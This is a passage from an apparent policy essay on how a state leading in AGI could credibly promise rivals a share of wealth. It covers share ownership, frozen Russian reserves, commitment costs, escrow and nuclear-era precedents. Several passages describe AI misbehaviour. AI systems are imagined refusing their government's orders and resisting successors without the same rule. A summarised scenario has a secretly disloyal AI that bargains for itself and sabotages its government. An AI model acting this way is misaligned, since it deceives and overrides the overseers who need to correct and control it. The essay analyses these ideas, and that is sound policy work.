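A rival could also own part of the companies that profit from AI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that private companies develop AGI under rules set by their host government, and that people and governments worldwide be able to buy shares in them. He considers the present situation roughly like this, since Alphabet and Meta are already publicly traded. In a preamble to a later version, he wrote that he wanted to develop the idea enough to compare it with others and did not hold it with great conviction.

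In his most detailed example, a single American company leads the development of AGI. Strategic rivals may buy its shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. The shares come in three classes, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone can buy Class A shares, but countries must accept a framework for responsible AI before their citizens can buy the others. Suppose there are 100 shares with equal rights to profits, of which 80 are Class A, 19 are Class B and one is Class C. A rival that held 20 Class A shares would receive a fifth of the profits but have only 1.6 per cent of the votes. If it accepted the framework and replaced 19 of them with Class B shares, it would have 15 per cent of the votes.

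Unlike the other forms, shares would let a rival buy a claim on future wealth at today's price. Suppose investors think a company has a 10 per cent chance of being worth 100 and will otherwise be worth nothing. A fifth of it should cost about 2, and would be worth 20 if the company succeeded. The shares would in effect insure the rival against falling behind, and the leader would not have to give anything away. But they would become valuable when the leader was strongest and had least to fear from refusing to honour the rival's claim.

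The return on shares depends on the company's profits, not on the whole economy. If several AI companies competed hard, their customers would get most of the gains and a foreign shareholder might get little. The host government also taxes the profits before anyone abroad receives them. If profits were 100 and the tax were 20 per cent, a rival that owned a fifth of the company would receive 16. If the tax rose to 80 per cent, the rival would receive 4, even though it still owned the same shares. Bostrom wants the United States to promise not to impose confiscatory taxes. A confiscatory tax on all profits would also hurt American shareholders, who would lobby against it, but a tax only on dividends paid to the rival would have few domestic opponents.

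Under existing American practice, the rival would have little control over the company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can block foreign attempts to gain control of a company, and sometimes even to buy a large minority stake. It can also limit foreign investors' votes and access to information. In Bostrom's model the United States could also restrict exports, so a Chinese fund might own a fifth of a company whose best products it was not allowed to buy. He accepts that rivals might continue their own programmes for this reason, even if they were confident that their property was safe. Unless it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous, he hopes only that they would pursue those programmes less urgently.

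Bostrom also wants members of each country's elite to invest personally, because they would then have a reason to oppose seizure and sabotage. This might help where rulers do not share in what their country receives, but a government might regard officials with large stakes in American AI companies as compromised.

### What happened to Russia's reserves

Russia held a great deal of wealth in the West when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The European Union and its allies immobilised about €300 billion of it at the start of the invasion, according to The Brussels Times' *Interest earnings on frozen Russian assets decreased last year* (2026). Most of this was at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for other institutions. Euroclear's holding had reached €204 billion, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues, costing Euroclear hundreds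 of millions* (2026).

The European Union has taken most of what Russia's assets earn without confiscating the assets themselves. According to Euroclear's *Results for the year ending 31 December 2025* (2026), the company earned €5 billion in interest on them that year and set aside €3.3 billion for a contribution that the European Union uses to support Ukraine, including its defence against Russia. The Kyiv Independent counted about €8 billion in such payments between July 2024 and August 2026.

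The terms also became stricter over time. EU member states had to renew the original sanctions unanimously every six months, so in principle one government could have ended them. In December 2025 the EU adopted a separate ban on transferring the central bank's assets. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the ban would keep the assets immobilised even if the sanctions lapsed. The EU called the ban temporary in the regulation, but it was open-ended in practice.

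Russia had little recourse outside its own courts. In May 2026, a Moscow court upheld the central bank's claim against Euroclear for about 18.2 trillion roubles, or $249 billion (Τα Νέα, *Δικαστήριο της Μόσχας δικαίωσε την Κεντρική Τράπεζα της Ρωσίας για την δέσμευση*, 2026). Euroclear's lawyers said the court had violated the company's right to a fair trial. The ruling can cause trouble for Euroclear but can't force it to hand over money in Brussels.

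The treatment of Russia's frozen assets partly supports Bostrom's confidence in property rights. European leaders considered using the assets to fund Ukraine, but Belgium's prime minister strongly opposed this, and they borrowed €90 billion on the financial markets instead. By late 2026 EU officials still ranked using the assets last among their options because they worried about the risks to Euroclear, which much of the financial system relies on. If even an invader's property has escaped outright confiscation, a rival that kept the peace could expect its shares to be safer.

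A rival can keep the title to an asset and still lose nearly all the benefit of it if the asset is frozen. The rival would also have to trust the leader's judgement of whether it had kept the peace. The leader might treat a cyberattack by an unknown group, or a dispute over a third country, as a reason to freeze the shares. Foreign holdings may not restrain a rival, either. Russia invaded Ukraine despite having about €300 billion in assets that its opponents could freeze, though it may not have expected them to freeze so much.

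The critics collected in *open global investment comparisons and critique* doubt that even the United States could credibly promise to respect foreign investors' property. Bostrom replies that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors still expect it to honour its financial commitments. That is fair evidence about ordinary times, but much weaker evidence about a period when one country is pulling far ahead and AI companies are making enormous profits. Bostrom himself thinks these companies may be more exposed to nationalisation than defence contractors, since they would be richer and employ fewer people.

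He suggests putting data centres in several countries, so that other governments could seize some of them if the United States broke its word. He also describes an off switch like the one in Plan A, except that several countries would share it. American data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could shut the data centres down, so a rival would need five others to join it. A rival that could shut them down alone would have much safer shares, but it could also stop the leader's AI during an unrelated quarrel.

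### What is hard to take back

The table compares the forms by the four tests.

| Form | Can the leader withdraw it? | Does it strengthen the rival? | Can the rival check delivery? | Does it keep its value as the economy grows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off payment | Not once the rival has spent it | Yes, at once | Easily | No |
| Fixed annual payment | Yes, by stopping | Gradually | Easily | No |
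| Percentage of output | Yes, by stopping | Increasingly | Only if it trusts the leader's accounts | Yes |
| Metered access | Yes, very quickly | Somewhat | Partly, since better models may be secret | Yes, if it covers the newest models |
| Chips | Not without built-in controls | Yes | Easily | Only with further deliveries |
| Technical knowledge | No | Yes, if it has enough chips | Partly, since newer methods may be secret | Only with further transfers |
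| Joint laboratory | Only the computing power and future models | Most of all | Best, through its own staff | Yes, while the laboratory leads |
| Company shares | Yes, by freezing or taxing them | A little, if votes are limited | Through audited accounts | Yes, if AI profits grow |

The forms that are hardest for the leader to take back are mostly the ones that shrink its lead. A rival can use knowledge and chip factories without the leader's permission, which makes them secure but also helps the rival compete. Access and ownership shares depend on the leader's computers or courts, which preserves the lead but makes them easy to withdraw.

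Some kinds of help would be hard for the leader to take back but would add little directly to the rival's military strength. The leader could build power stations and hospitals in the rival's country, or teach it to make new medicines. Dennis and colleagues make a similar case for narrow applications in health and agriculture, which they think carry less risk of military use than general-purpose systems. The rival could still move some of the money it saved on hospitals to its army.

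Combining these forms could soften the trade-off further. The leader might offer metered access to its newest model and hand over full copies of older ones after a delay. If it later cut off access, the rival would still have the last copy it received, and would lose perhaps a year's progress instead of everything. This resembles the knowledge-sharing deal in the previous section, which keeps the gap constant. The mixed arrangement works less well if AI research speeds up so much that a year's delay gives the leader an overwhelming advantage, and it depends on the older models being safe to hand over.

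Shares could also be combined with data centres on the rival's territory. The rival could seize the buildings if the leader froze the rival's shares, and the leader could stop supplying new chips and models if the rival seized the buildings. Both would lose from a quarrel, though the rival would probably lose more as the existing chips aged.

A more general mixture would combine a minimum that the leader can't take back with larger benefits that it can. The minimum would have to be worth about as much to the rival as fighting. In the two-period example, that was only 0.4 per cent of tomorrow's output if every doubling of wealth was worth the same to the rival. Durable civilian goods and a few years of transferred knowledge might provide that without closing much of the gap. If every unit of wealth was worth the same to the rival, the minimum would have to be worth about 40 per cent of tomorrow's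 output. No leader could provide that much in a form it couldn't take back and still keep a large lead.

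## What could make the promise binding?

A leader that wants to stay well ahead can't irrevocably hand over everything it owes, so part of its offer has to remain a promise. The promise will hold if breaking it later would harm the leader more than keeping it, or if breaking it is impossible. Patell and Guest looked for ways to secure a related promise, that the United States will not use powerful AI to threaten its adversaries' survival. They do not discuss payments, but a leader could use the same methods to guarantee a share of its wealth.

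A promise to pay is easier to check than a promise of restraint, because the rival knows at once when the money hasn't arrived but may not see preparations for an attack. The promise to pay is probably harder to keep, though, because the government has to spend money every year, which restraint doesn't always require.

### Why guarantees wear out

A penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a leader whose wealth and power have grown enormously. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. Suppose that the leader in the previous section, whose output of 100 grew by 20 per cent a year, has promised its rival 5 per cent of its output. As a guarantee, it deposits 20 with a neutral country, which will keep the money if the payments stop. That is a fifth of the leader's output, far more than any government has put up for such a purpose. Yet if the leader stopped paying at once,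 it would save 5 in the first year and almost 27 by the end of the fourth, more than the deposit it lost.

The leader's intentions can change too, which Patell and Guest call the type-shift problem. Theories of signalling usually treat a state as having fixed preferences that other states try to discover. But new people take office, and the same people want different things once they can get them. A rival may therefore believe that today's president is sincere and still doubt the promise, because it cannot know who will hold office when domination becomes possible. Patell and Guest add that nobody in government has ever held that much power, so a rival has no past behaviour to judge from and may assume the worst. Payments could also end without any sinister motive, if a candidate won an election by promising to stop sending money to a foreign rival.

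### Taking on costs

Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost that a leader could take on to be believed, with a simple model of each in their appendices. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It chooses a cost *m*, and the rival then attacks or waits. An attack costs each side *c*. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it. An aggressive leader gains *V*<sub>D</sub> by using it, a restrained leader gains nothing, and the rival loses *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is greater than *c*. Peace is worth 0 to both sides. The table gives an aggressive leader's payoffs.

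| Type of cost | If the rival attacks | If the leader keeps its promise | If the leader breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | −*c* | 0 | *V*<sub>D</sub> − *m* |
| Sunk costs | −*c* − *m* | −*m* | *V*<sub>D</sub> − *m* |
| Installment costs | −*c* | −*m* | *V*<sub>D</sub> − *m* |
| Reducible costs | −*c* − *m* | 0 | *V*<sub>D</sub> − *m* |

*Tying hands* means arranging to suffer a penalty only if one breaks one's word. A president might announce, with the support of Congress, that the rival will receive 5 per cent of output every year, so that defaulting would damage the country's reputation. In the model this works if *m* is at least *V*<sub>D</sub>, because then even an aggressive leader does better by keeping its promise. Patell and Guest doubt that the damage to reputation could ever be that large. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an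 adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Foreign governments can punish a default only if the leader still needs something from them, and a dominant leader might not. Such a leader might still prefer being admired to being feared, but Patell and Guest think this preference is probably too weak to make the promise credible by itself.

*Sunk costs* are costs that a leader pays now and never recovers, such as the cost of building power stations and hospitals in the rival's country before the AI boom begins. They don't change what the leader will prefer to do later, and they don't help the rival tell which kind of leader it faces. Suppose *c* is 30 and *V*<sub>D</sub> is 100. A restrained leader would pay up to 30 to avoid an attack. An aggressive leader would pay up to 130, because it also wants to keep its chance of domination, so it can match any gesture the restrained leader is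 willing to make. The hospitals are still worth something to the rival as a payment, but they aren't evidence that more will follow.

*Installment costs* come due in later years whatever the leader does. For example, the leader could borrow money from its own citizens, give it to the rival at once, and repay the loan over thirty years. It would owe its citizens the same amount whether or not it turned on the rival, so the debt would not affect that choice, and an aggressive leader would again be the more willing to sign. The rival would not have to trust the leader, since the leader's creditors would bear the risk of default. But citizens can lend only what today's economy produces, which would not satisfy a rival that wants a large share of tomorrow's output.

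*Reducible costs* are costs that a leader pays up front and recovers by behaving well. The deposit with a neutral country works this way if the leader gets it back for keeping its promise. As with tying hands, the deposit must be worth at least *V*<sub>D</sub> in the model. A leader that broke its promise would lose something material, so nobody has to rely on voters or foreign governments to punish it. Patell and Guest consider this among the more promising kinds of cost, although states have used reducible costs to show that they will fight, not that they will hold back.

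When tying hands or a deposit works in the model, it usually doesn't reveal the leader's intentions, because both kinds of leader make the promise and the penalty keeps both to it. An aggressive leader would refuse, and so reveal itself, only if it thought leaving its advantage unused was even worse than being attacked, perhaps because the rival might catch up.

The model also gives a threshold for the type-shift problem. If a restrained leader has a probability *p* of turning aggressive and breaking its promise, the rival should wait only if *p* is no more than *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>. A rival that would lose 30 from war and 300 from subjugation should therefore tolerate a probability of up to 10 per cent. Patell and Guest present such a shift as a way that tying hands can fail. But a penalty greater than *V*<sub>D</sub> would restrain the leader even after it turned aggressive, so the shift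 matters only if the penalty was too small or the new government values domination more than expected.

### Removing the option

A *foreclosure guarantee* makes it difficult or impossible for the leader to subjugate its rival, so the rival no longer has to rely on the leader's intentions. The leader might build AI systems that cannot design overwhelming weapons, or that refuse to do so even when its government orders them to. For a wealth share, the leader might similarly build an AI system that collects its taxes, transfers the rival's percentage automatically, and refuses any instruction to stop.

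Developers can't yet make AI systems reliably refuse prohibited requests. Even if they could, a government that held a model's weights could easily retrain it to comply. The rival would have to confirm that every powerful system it knew about had the required limits, and that the leader had no secret systems without them. Inspecting a system closely enough to check its limits could reveal how to build it. And an AI that only did harmless-looking science could still make discoveries that led to weapons.

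Patell and Guest also raise the problem of succession. Because AI systems help build their successors, the leader could use a system that kept the promise to build one that did not. To prevent this, each system would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same rule. That would be extremely hard to arrange. It would also be dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct the goals of an AI that has turned out badly, and anyone who learned how to make a rule permanent could also lock a terrible one into every future system.

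Washington could take weaker steps now. American AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, and these could include respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter. The president could appoint military leaders who have a record of restraint. Congress could demand a greater say over the use of force. Patell and Guest warn that the wording would matter, because a 2014 bill covered only combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and last only hours. Congress could also approve the payments permanently, so that a government hostile to them would have to pass a new law to stop them instead of leaving them out of a budget.

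Patell and Guest think none of these measures would be enough alone, but several together might be. The measures also carry some risk of backfiring. If Washington published rules for weapons designed by AI, a rival might conclude that such weapons were close and bring forward the attack that the rules were supposed to prevent.

### Escrow, active shields and automatic degradation

Patell and Guest also sketch three mechanisms that would bind the leader more tightly, but these depend partly on technology nobody has built. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they are not sure it should.

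*Escrow* is the deposit on a larger scale. A third party holds something valuable, which the leader loses if it breaks its word. If the leader eventually gets the deposit back, it can wait until then to break its promise. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips to avoid this. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely for as long as it likes. That country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Plan A's data centres in Mongolia and Canada would work in a similar way.

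The size of the deposit is harder to settle, because it has to outweigh the gains from domination without being so large that no government would agree to it. Patell and Guest suggest increasing it as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical treasures. A leader strong enough to crush its rival might also be strong enough to take the deposit back, though it would have to strike both at once, before the holder could destroy the chips.

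If the promise concerned payments, the leader could get out of it less conspicuously by not replacing the escrowed chips as they aged. Suppose a fifth of the world's computing power is in escrow abroad and the world total doubles every year. If the leader keeps all new chips at home, the escrowed share falls to 5 per cent in two years, and the leader can then stop paying without losing much. The agreement would have to specify the share held abroad and treat any shortfall as a breach.

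In the 1980s, Drexler proposed *active shields*, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A leader whose weapons could not strike first would have trouble preventing its rival from resuming the race after a missed payment, although the shields would not make the leader pay. The rival would have to be sure that the locks preventing a first strike were real, that they covered most of the leader's arsenal, and that the leader was not building unlocked replacements. The sensors would also have to be very hard to fool, because the leader might fake an attack on itself to release the weapons, and the rival might hide a real one to keep them locked. Each side would have a reason to propose triggers that it secretly knew how to deceive. A simpler lock might be safer, such as one that disables a missile over the rival's territory, because working out where a missile is requires much less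 judgement than working out who started a war.

*Automatic degradation* would lock or destroy some of the leader's assets if it broke its promise, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres after a first strike. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a partial precedent. If a party reported a serious breach to the UN Security Council, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

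This mechanism may suit payments better than restraint, because a bank can confirm whether a transfer has arrived, whereas a first strike is very difficult to detect quickly from sensor data, especially under deception. The rival would have an incentive to deny being paid, so a third party would have to keep the records. A false alarm could still be disastrous if hospitals and power grids depended on the data centres that shut down. A gradual penalty, such as a loss of 1 per cent of computing power for every week of delay, would leave time to correct mistakes. As with escrow, the leader could still avoid the penalty by building new data centres outside the system.

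### Bargaining before anyone knows who will lead

The eventual leader would find it easier to accept these constraints before it was sure of leading. Bostrom and colleagues compared an early agreement to insurance, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies the idea to the United States and China. Each could promise that if it reached superintelligence first, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both should want this, because a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources is better than a 20 per cent chance of having everything.

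That comparison assumes satiable wants. Suppose each country holds half of an economy that will grow a thousandfold, and a country that loses the race keeps only what it has today. If every doubling of wealth is worth the same, a 20 per cent chance of winning everything is worth as much as receiving 2.3 times today's whole economy for certain. The guarantee would provide 200 times today's economy. If instead every extra unit of wealth is worth the same, the gamble and the guarantee are worth almost the same, and a country might as well race.

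American companies are ahead, so the two governments are no longer equally uncertain about who will win. A deal is still possible, though. Under the same assumptions, a country that valued each doubling of its wealth equally would prefer a guaranteed half to a 90 per cent chance of everything. But if it valued every unit of wealth equally, it would refuse a guaranteed half as soon as it thought its chance of winning was better than even.

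Agreeing early makes the deal attractive to both sides, but the winner still has to keep its promise later, when it would rather not. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that a binding agreement is possible "in principle". Signing early gives governments time to set up the treaties and institutions needed to make it binding, which can take years. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain among democratic countries, so that no single government can take complete control. This might let America's allies hold the United States to a promise, but it would not give China that power.

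### Leaving the rival able to retaliate

The leader could also let the rival keep its nuclear deterrent, which any decisive advantage would have to overcome. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, note that in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give priority to nuclear forces that a first strike could not reliably destroy, and that Chinese strategists also see mutual vulnerability as the basis of stability. An AI leader could similarly promise not to build defences against its rival's missiles, or not to hunt its submarines. The rival would not have to rely entirely on trust, because it could add missiles or hide them better if the leader cheated.

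In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr attributes the peace between the nuclear powers in the Cold War to their secure ability to retaliate. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Since he thinks they trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, he also wants the United States to disperse, hide and harden its data centres, so that no attacker could expect to escape a response. He doubts that AI will suddenly make it possible to disarm a great power, because he expects progress to come in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. If he is right, a rival's nuclear deterrent will survive without the leader's help.

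A nuclear deterrent could protect a rival from conquest, but it is a poor way to enforce the deal, because nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a missed payment. The rival would need a smaller threat that it would be willing to carry out, such as withholding a component or material that the leader's factories can't run without. In Stafford and Trager's model, the threat to resume racing has this role. Leverage over supplies also weakens over time, because a leader with very capable AI could find a substitute or learn to make the component itself. The rival might keep its leverage longer if the treaty required both sides to keep buying essential parts from each other, with inspectors watching for stockpiles and duplicate factories.

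### A treaty enforced by a jointly built AI

The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), has AI systems enforce the agreement. In one of its two endings, the United States slows down to make its AI safe, and the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty in 2028. Both countries replace their AI systems with jointly designed versions that will comply with the treaty. They also replace their chips, at the same pace, with new ones that run only these systems and reveal any tampering. Once this is done, neither country can break the treaty without alerting the other in time for it to shut down the cheater's chips.

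If this worked, it would solve the power-shift problem, because the enforcer would grow more capable along with the leader. It would also help with the type-shift problem, since a new president could not order the AI to ignore the treaty. The treaty could include a wealth share, paid out by the AI that ran the leader's economy. But the arrangement has nearly all the difficulties of foreclosure guarantees. Both countries would have to understand the joint AI well enough to know that it would do what they had agreed, find every chip, and get through the replacement period while their old systems were still running.

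The scenario gives a rival reasons to be wary. China's AI is secretly disloyal to its government and bargains on its own behalf. When pro-democracy protests spread in China around 2030, AI systems sabotage the Party's attempts to suppress the protests. The scenario presents this as the hopeful ending. A Chinese official would learn from it that letting advanced AI negotiate and enforce a treaty could cost the Party its power even if the treaty held. Such an agreement would therefore be credible only if the rival could build and check its own half without relying on AI it did not trust, which would be hardest for a rival far behind the leader.

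### Does any commitment work when survival is at stake?

Katzke and Futerman think commitments between states are too weak for this problem. A commitment works by changing the payoffs so that keeping one's word becomes the better choice. A public statement does this slightly by putting the state's reputation at risk. But they argue that no realistic commitment will change the payoffs enough if a state believes its survival depends on the outcome. The tying-hands model supports this conclusion, because it requires the penalty for breaking a promise to be as large as the gains from domination.

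They recommend verification instead. They describe the choice between racing to superintelligence and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back provided the other does. In their illustration, both states receive 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it receives 2 and the other 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11 per cent likely to do so. Inspections leave the payoffs unchanged and only have to raise each state's confidence above that level, so they could be quite unreliable and still work.

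Inspections could support an agreement not to build superintelligence, but they would not make a promise to share wealth binding on a state that had already built it. In Katzke and Futerman's game, both states prefer mutual restraint because they expect racing to end in war, in loss of control of the AI, or in a few people seizing power at home. A state that has built superintelligence and avoided those outcomes no longer has the same reason to cooperate. Inspectors could report that it had stopped paying, but they could not give it a reason to start again. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats as an open question whether credible non-aggression or benefit sharing could help countries move from threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects to a verified agreement.

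Patell and Guest concede much of the objection. If a rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it against the rival, most of the measures they propose would probably fail. But they expect real rivals to be less certain, and so to need less reassurance. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that the United States would abuse it. It may also expect to catch up later, in which case the promise only has to last until then.

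Suppose, as before, that the rival would lose 30 from war and 300 from subjugation, so it will wait if the risk of subjugation is no more than 10 per cent. It thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would abuse it. The risk of subjugation is then about 14 per cent, and the rival attacks. If diplomacy, laws and escrow halved the chance of abuse, the risk would fall to about 7 per cent and the rival would wait, even though it still saw a 30 per cent chance that the United States would break its word if it gained the advantage.

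A share of the wealth also raises the threshold. Patell and Guest set the value of peace at zero, but a rival that receives a share worth *S* whenever it is not subjugated should accept any risk up to (*c* + *S*)/(*V*<sub>B</sub> + *S*). If the share is worth 60, the threshold rises from 10 to 25 per cent, and the rival in the example would wait even without the added reassurance. Money and restraint can therefore partly substitute for each other, but only if the rival expects to be paid. The model also leaves out anything the rival might win by attacking, so it describes a state motivated by fear. A state that hopes to capture the boom for itself would still demand the large share calculated in the two-period example.

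How uncertain real governments are is partly an empirical question. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would go to war over superintelligence. Policymakers have no experience of it and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power for doing something that looks harmless. That would make a rival easy to reassure for now, but a government that doesn't believe in the danger has little reason to negotiate about it.

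This kind of uncertainty may not last. An AI that could find a submarine, or shut down an air-defence network in a demonstration, would sharply raise the first of the rival's three estimates, perhaps within weeks. If that estimate rose from 40 to 90 per cent, the combined risk in the example would be about 16 per cent even after the reassurance. The rival would then attack unless it also expected to be paid. A leader that waited until then to make its offer would have to persuade a frightened rival quickly, but the guarantees it would need take years to build.

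## What happened when states tried to buy a rival's consent?

In five well-known cases between 1946 and 1994, powerful states offered money, goods or technology in return for another state's agreement or restraint. The Soviet Union refused the first two offers.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented it on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June. He opened his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), by telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead".

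An international authority would own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Countries could still build atomic power stations. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would guarantee the elimination of its entire stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state could make a bomb. Violators would face automatic punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no government could use its Security Council veto to block the punishment.

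The order of the steps favoured the Americans. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and atomic facilities at the start, while the United States could keep its bombs, and go on making them, until near the end. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have left halfway through with valuable intelligence, having lost almost nothing. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time. He said that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their science and of their uranium, and that the plan required them to show both before Washington decided whether to continue.

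Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. The Security Council veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. The United States would have had to disarm first and rely on Soviet courts to punish Soviet violations. Historians doubt that the Soviets expected the United States to agree.

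On 31 December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, so they went no further. OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history, says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan, because so much was against it. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. By mid-1946 the American government had also lost whatever hope it had for the plan, and both sides were negotiating largely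 for propaganda.

Inspection was an obstacle even for people who wanted a deal. Inspectors who saw enough to reassure Washington would also have learned which sites to bomb. The Soviet Union had reason to fear this, since several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep it from getting atomic weapons. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Here the leading state considered preventive attack, because its lead was temporary.

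Many American officials did not realise how temporary their country's monopoly on the atomic bomb was. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to make up for it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. A leader that expects to stay ahead for many years has little reason to offer generous terms, and the United States made its offer when many of its officials expected a long lead.

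Baruch had worked from an earlier American draft, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which was better designed to reassure a rival. It would have spread the authority's reactors and plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. Plan A's foreign data centres are meant to do something similar. But under the earlier draft, too, the United States would have given up its bombs last, and there is no sign that Stalin would have accepted it.

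### The Marshall Plan, 1947

A year later, in a speech at Harvard on 5 June 1947, Secretary of State George Marshall suggested that the United States would help pay for Europe's recovery if the Europeans agreed on a joint programme. He did not exclude the Soviet Union. Between 1948 and 1952 the Marshall Plan gave more than $13 billion, or over $150 billion in today's money, to 16 countries in Western Europe, according to BTA's *July 8, 1947*.

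Moscow at first hoped to get some of the Marshall Plan money, although American officials at the time took the Soviet refusal as proof of hostility. Parrish and Narinsky (1994) describe this early interest in *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947*, using documents from the newly opened Soviet archives. The economist Evgenii Varga advised Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov that the United States was heading for a slump and had to lend abroad to sell its goods, even to borrowers who would never repay. If he was right, the Soviet Union could take American credits without accepting American conditions. On 22 June Molotov encouraged the Polish, Czechoslovak and Yugoslav governments to take part, and he brought a delegation of more than 100 people to Paris for talks with Britain and France.

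Molotov's instructions allowed him to accept aid, but not a joint European programme. Each country was to send Washington a list of what it needed. He was to reject any condition that infringed a country's sovereignty or kept Eastern Europe as a supplier of raw materials to the West, and to defend the Soviet claim to reparations from Germany. A former member of his staff said that he wanted something like Lend-Lease, the wartime programme under which the United States had supplied its allies.

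The British and French foreign ministers privately told the American ambassador in Paris that they hoped the Soviets would not cooperate. They had invited Molotov partly because openly excluding Moscow would have caused trouble with the large Communist parties in France and Italy. On 30 June Molotov learned from a Soviet spy report on private talks in London that Britain and the United States had already agreed to run the programme through European committees and to treat Germany as the key to recovery, and that they would oppose reparations from current German production. He left the Paris talks two days later.

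On 5 July Moscow told its allies to attend the follow-up conference, disrupt it and walk out with as many other delegations as they could, but by 8 July it was telling them to stay away. Czechoslovakia, which still had a coalition government, had already accepted its invitation. Stalin summoned its leaders to Moscow and made them withdraw.

Parrish concludes that the Soviets refused mainly because they feared American economic power. Poland and Czechoslovakia had been so eager for the money that Stalin could see how easily it might draw them away, and some in the West hoped it would. The British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told the Americans that Russia could not hold its satellites against the attraction of such help. Narinsky, a Russian historian, calls the refusal a serious blunder because it gave the Western governments what they wanted. He also thinks it followed from Stalin's priorities,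 since Stalin cared more about controlling Eastern Europe than about credits.

The Marshall Plan is only a partial test of buying consent, since the Americans and their allies designed it so that Moscow would probably refuse. It is better evidence of how a rival reacts to a generous offer to its neighbours. Within about a year, the Soviet Union had removed nearly all the remaining opposition parties from the governments of Eastern Europe, and the Communist parties of France and Italy had launched violent strikes. Amodei's plan to share the benefits of AI with a widening circle of countries could provoke a similar reaction if it reached countries that Beijing considered part of its own sphere.

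### Nuclear help and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

After these failures the United States tried sharing the civilian half of nuclear technology. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed turning fissionable material to peaceful uses, an initiative described in the reference article *Atoms for Peace*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. Suppliers asked recipients to promise to use the technology peacefully, but these promises could be weak. India's first nuclear device, tested in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

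The Non-Proliferation Treaty required more. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that no state with nuclear weapons should pass them to a state without them. Most countries objected, because they would be giving up the bomb permanently while five others kept it. Some of them were close to being able to build one. A 1958 American intelligence estimate had judged several of them capable of doing so within a decade.

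The two superpowers began revising the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968. Under Article III, states without the bomb accept IAEA inspections, which must not hamper their economic development. Under Article IV, every member agrees to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear uses. The nuclear powers also promised to work towards disarmament, but set no date for it.

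President Kennedy warned in 1963 of a vast increase in the number of nuclear-armed states. There are nine today, although about 40 countries could build the bomb. Stafford and Trager see the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a real example of the exchange in their model, in which a leader shares one kind of knowledge and the others give up pursuing another. They believe it also shows the Goldilocks effect. The superpowers agreed to share because some states were close to a bomb, and most of the others agreed to abstain because they were not too close.

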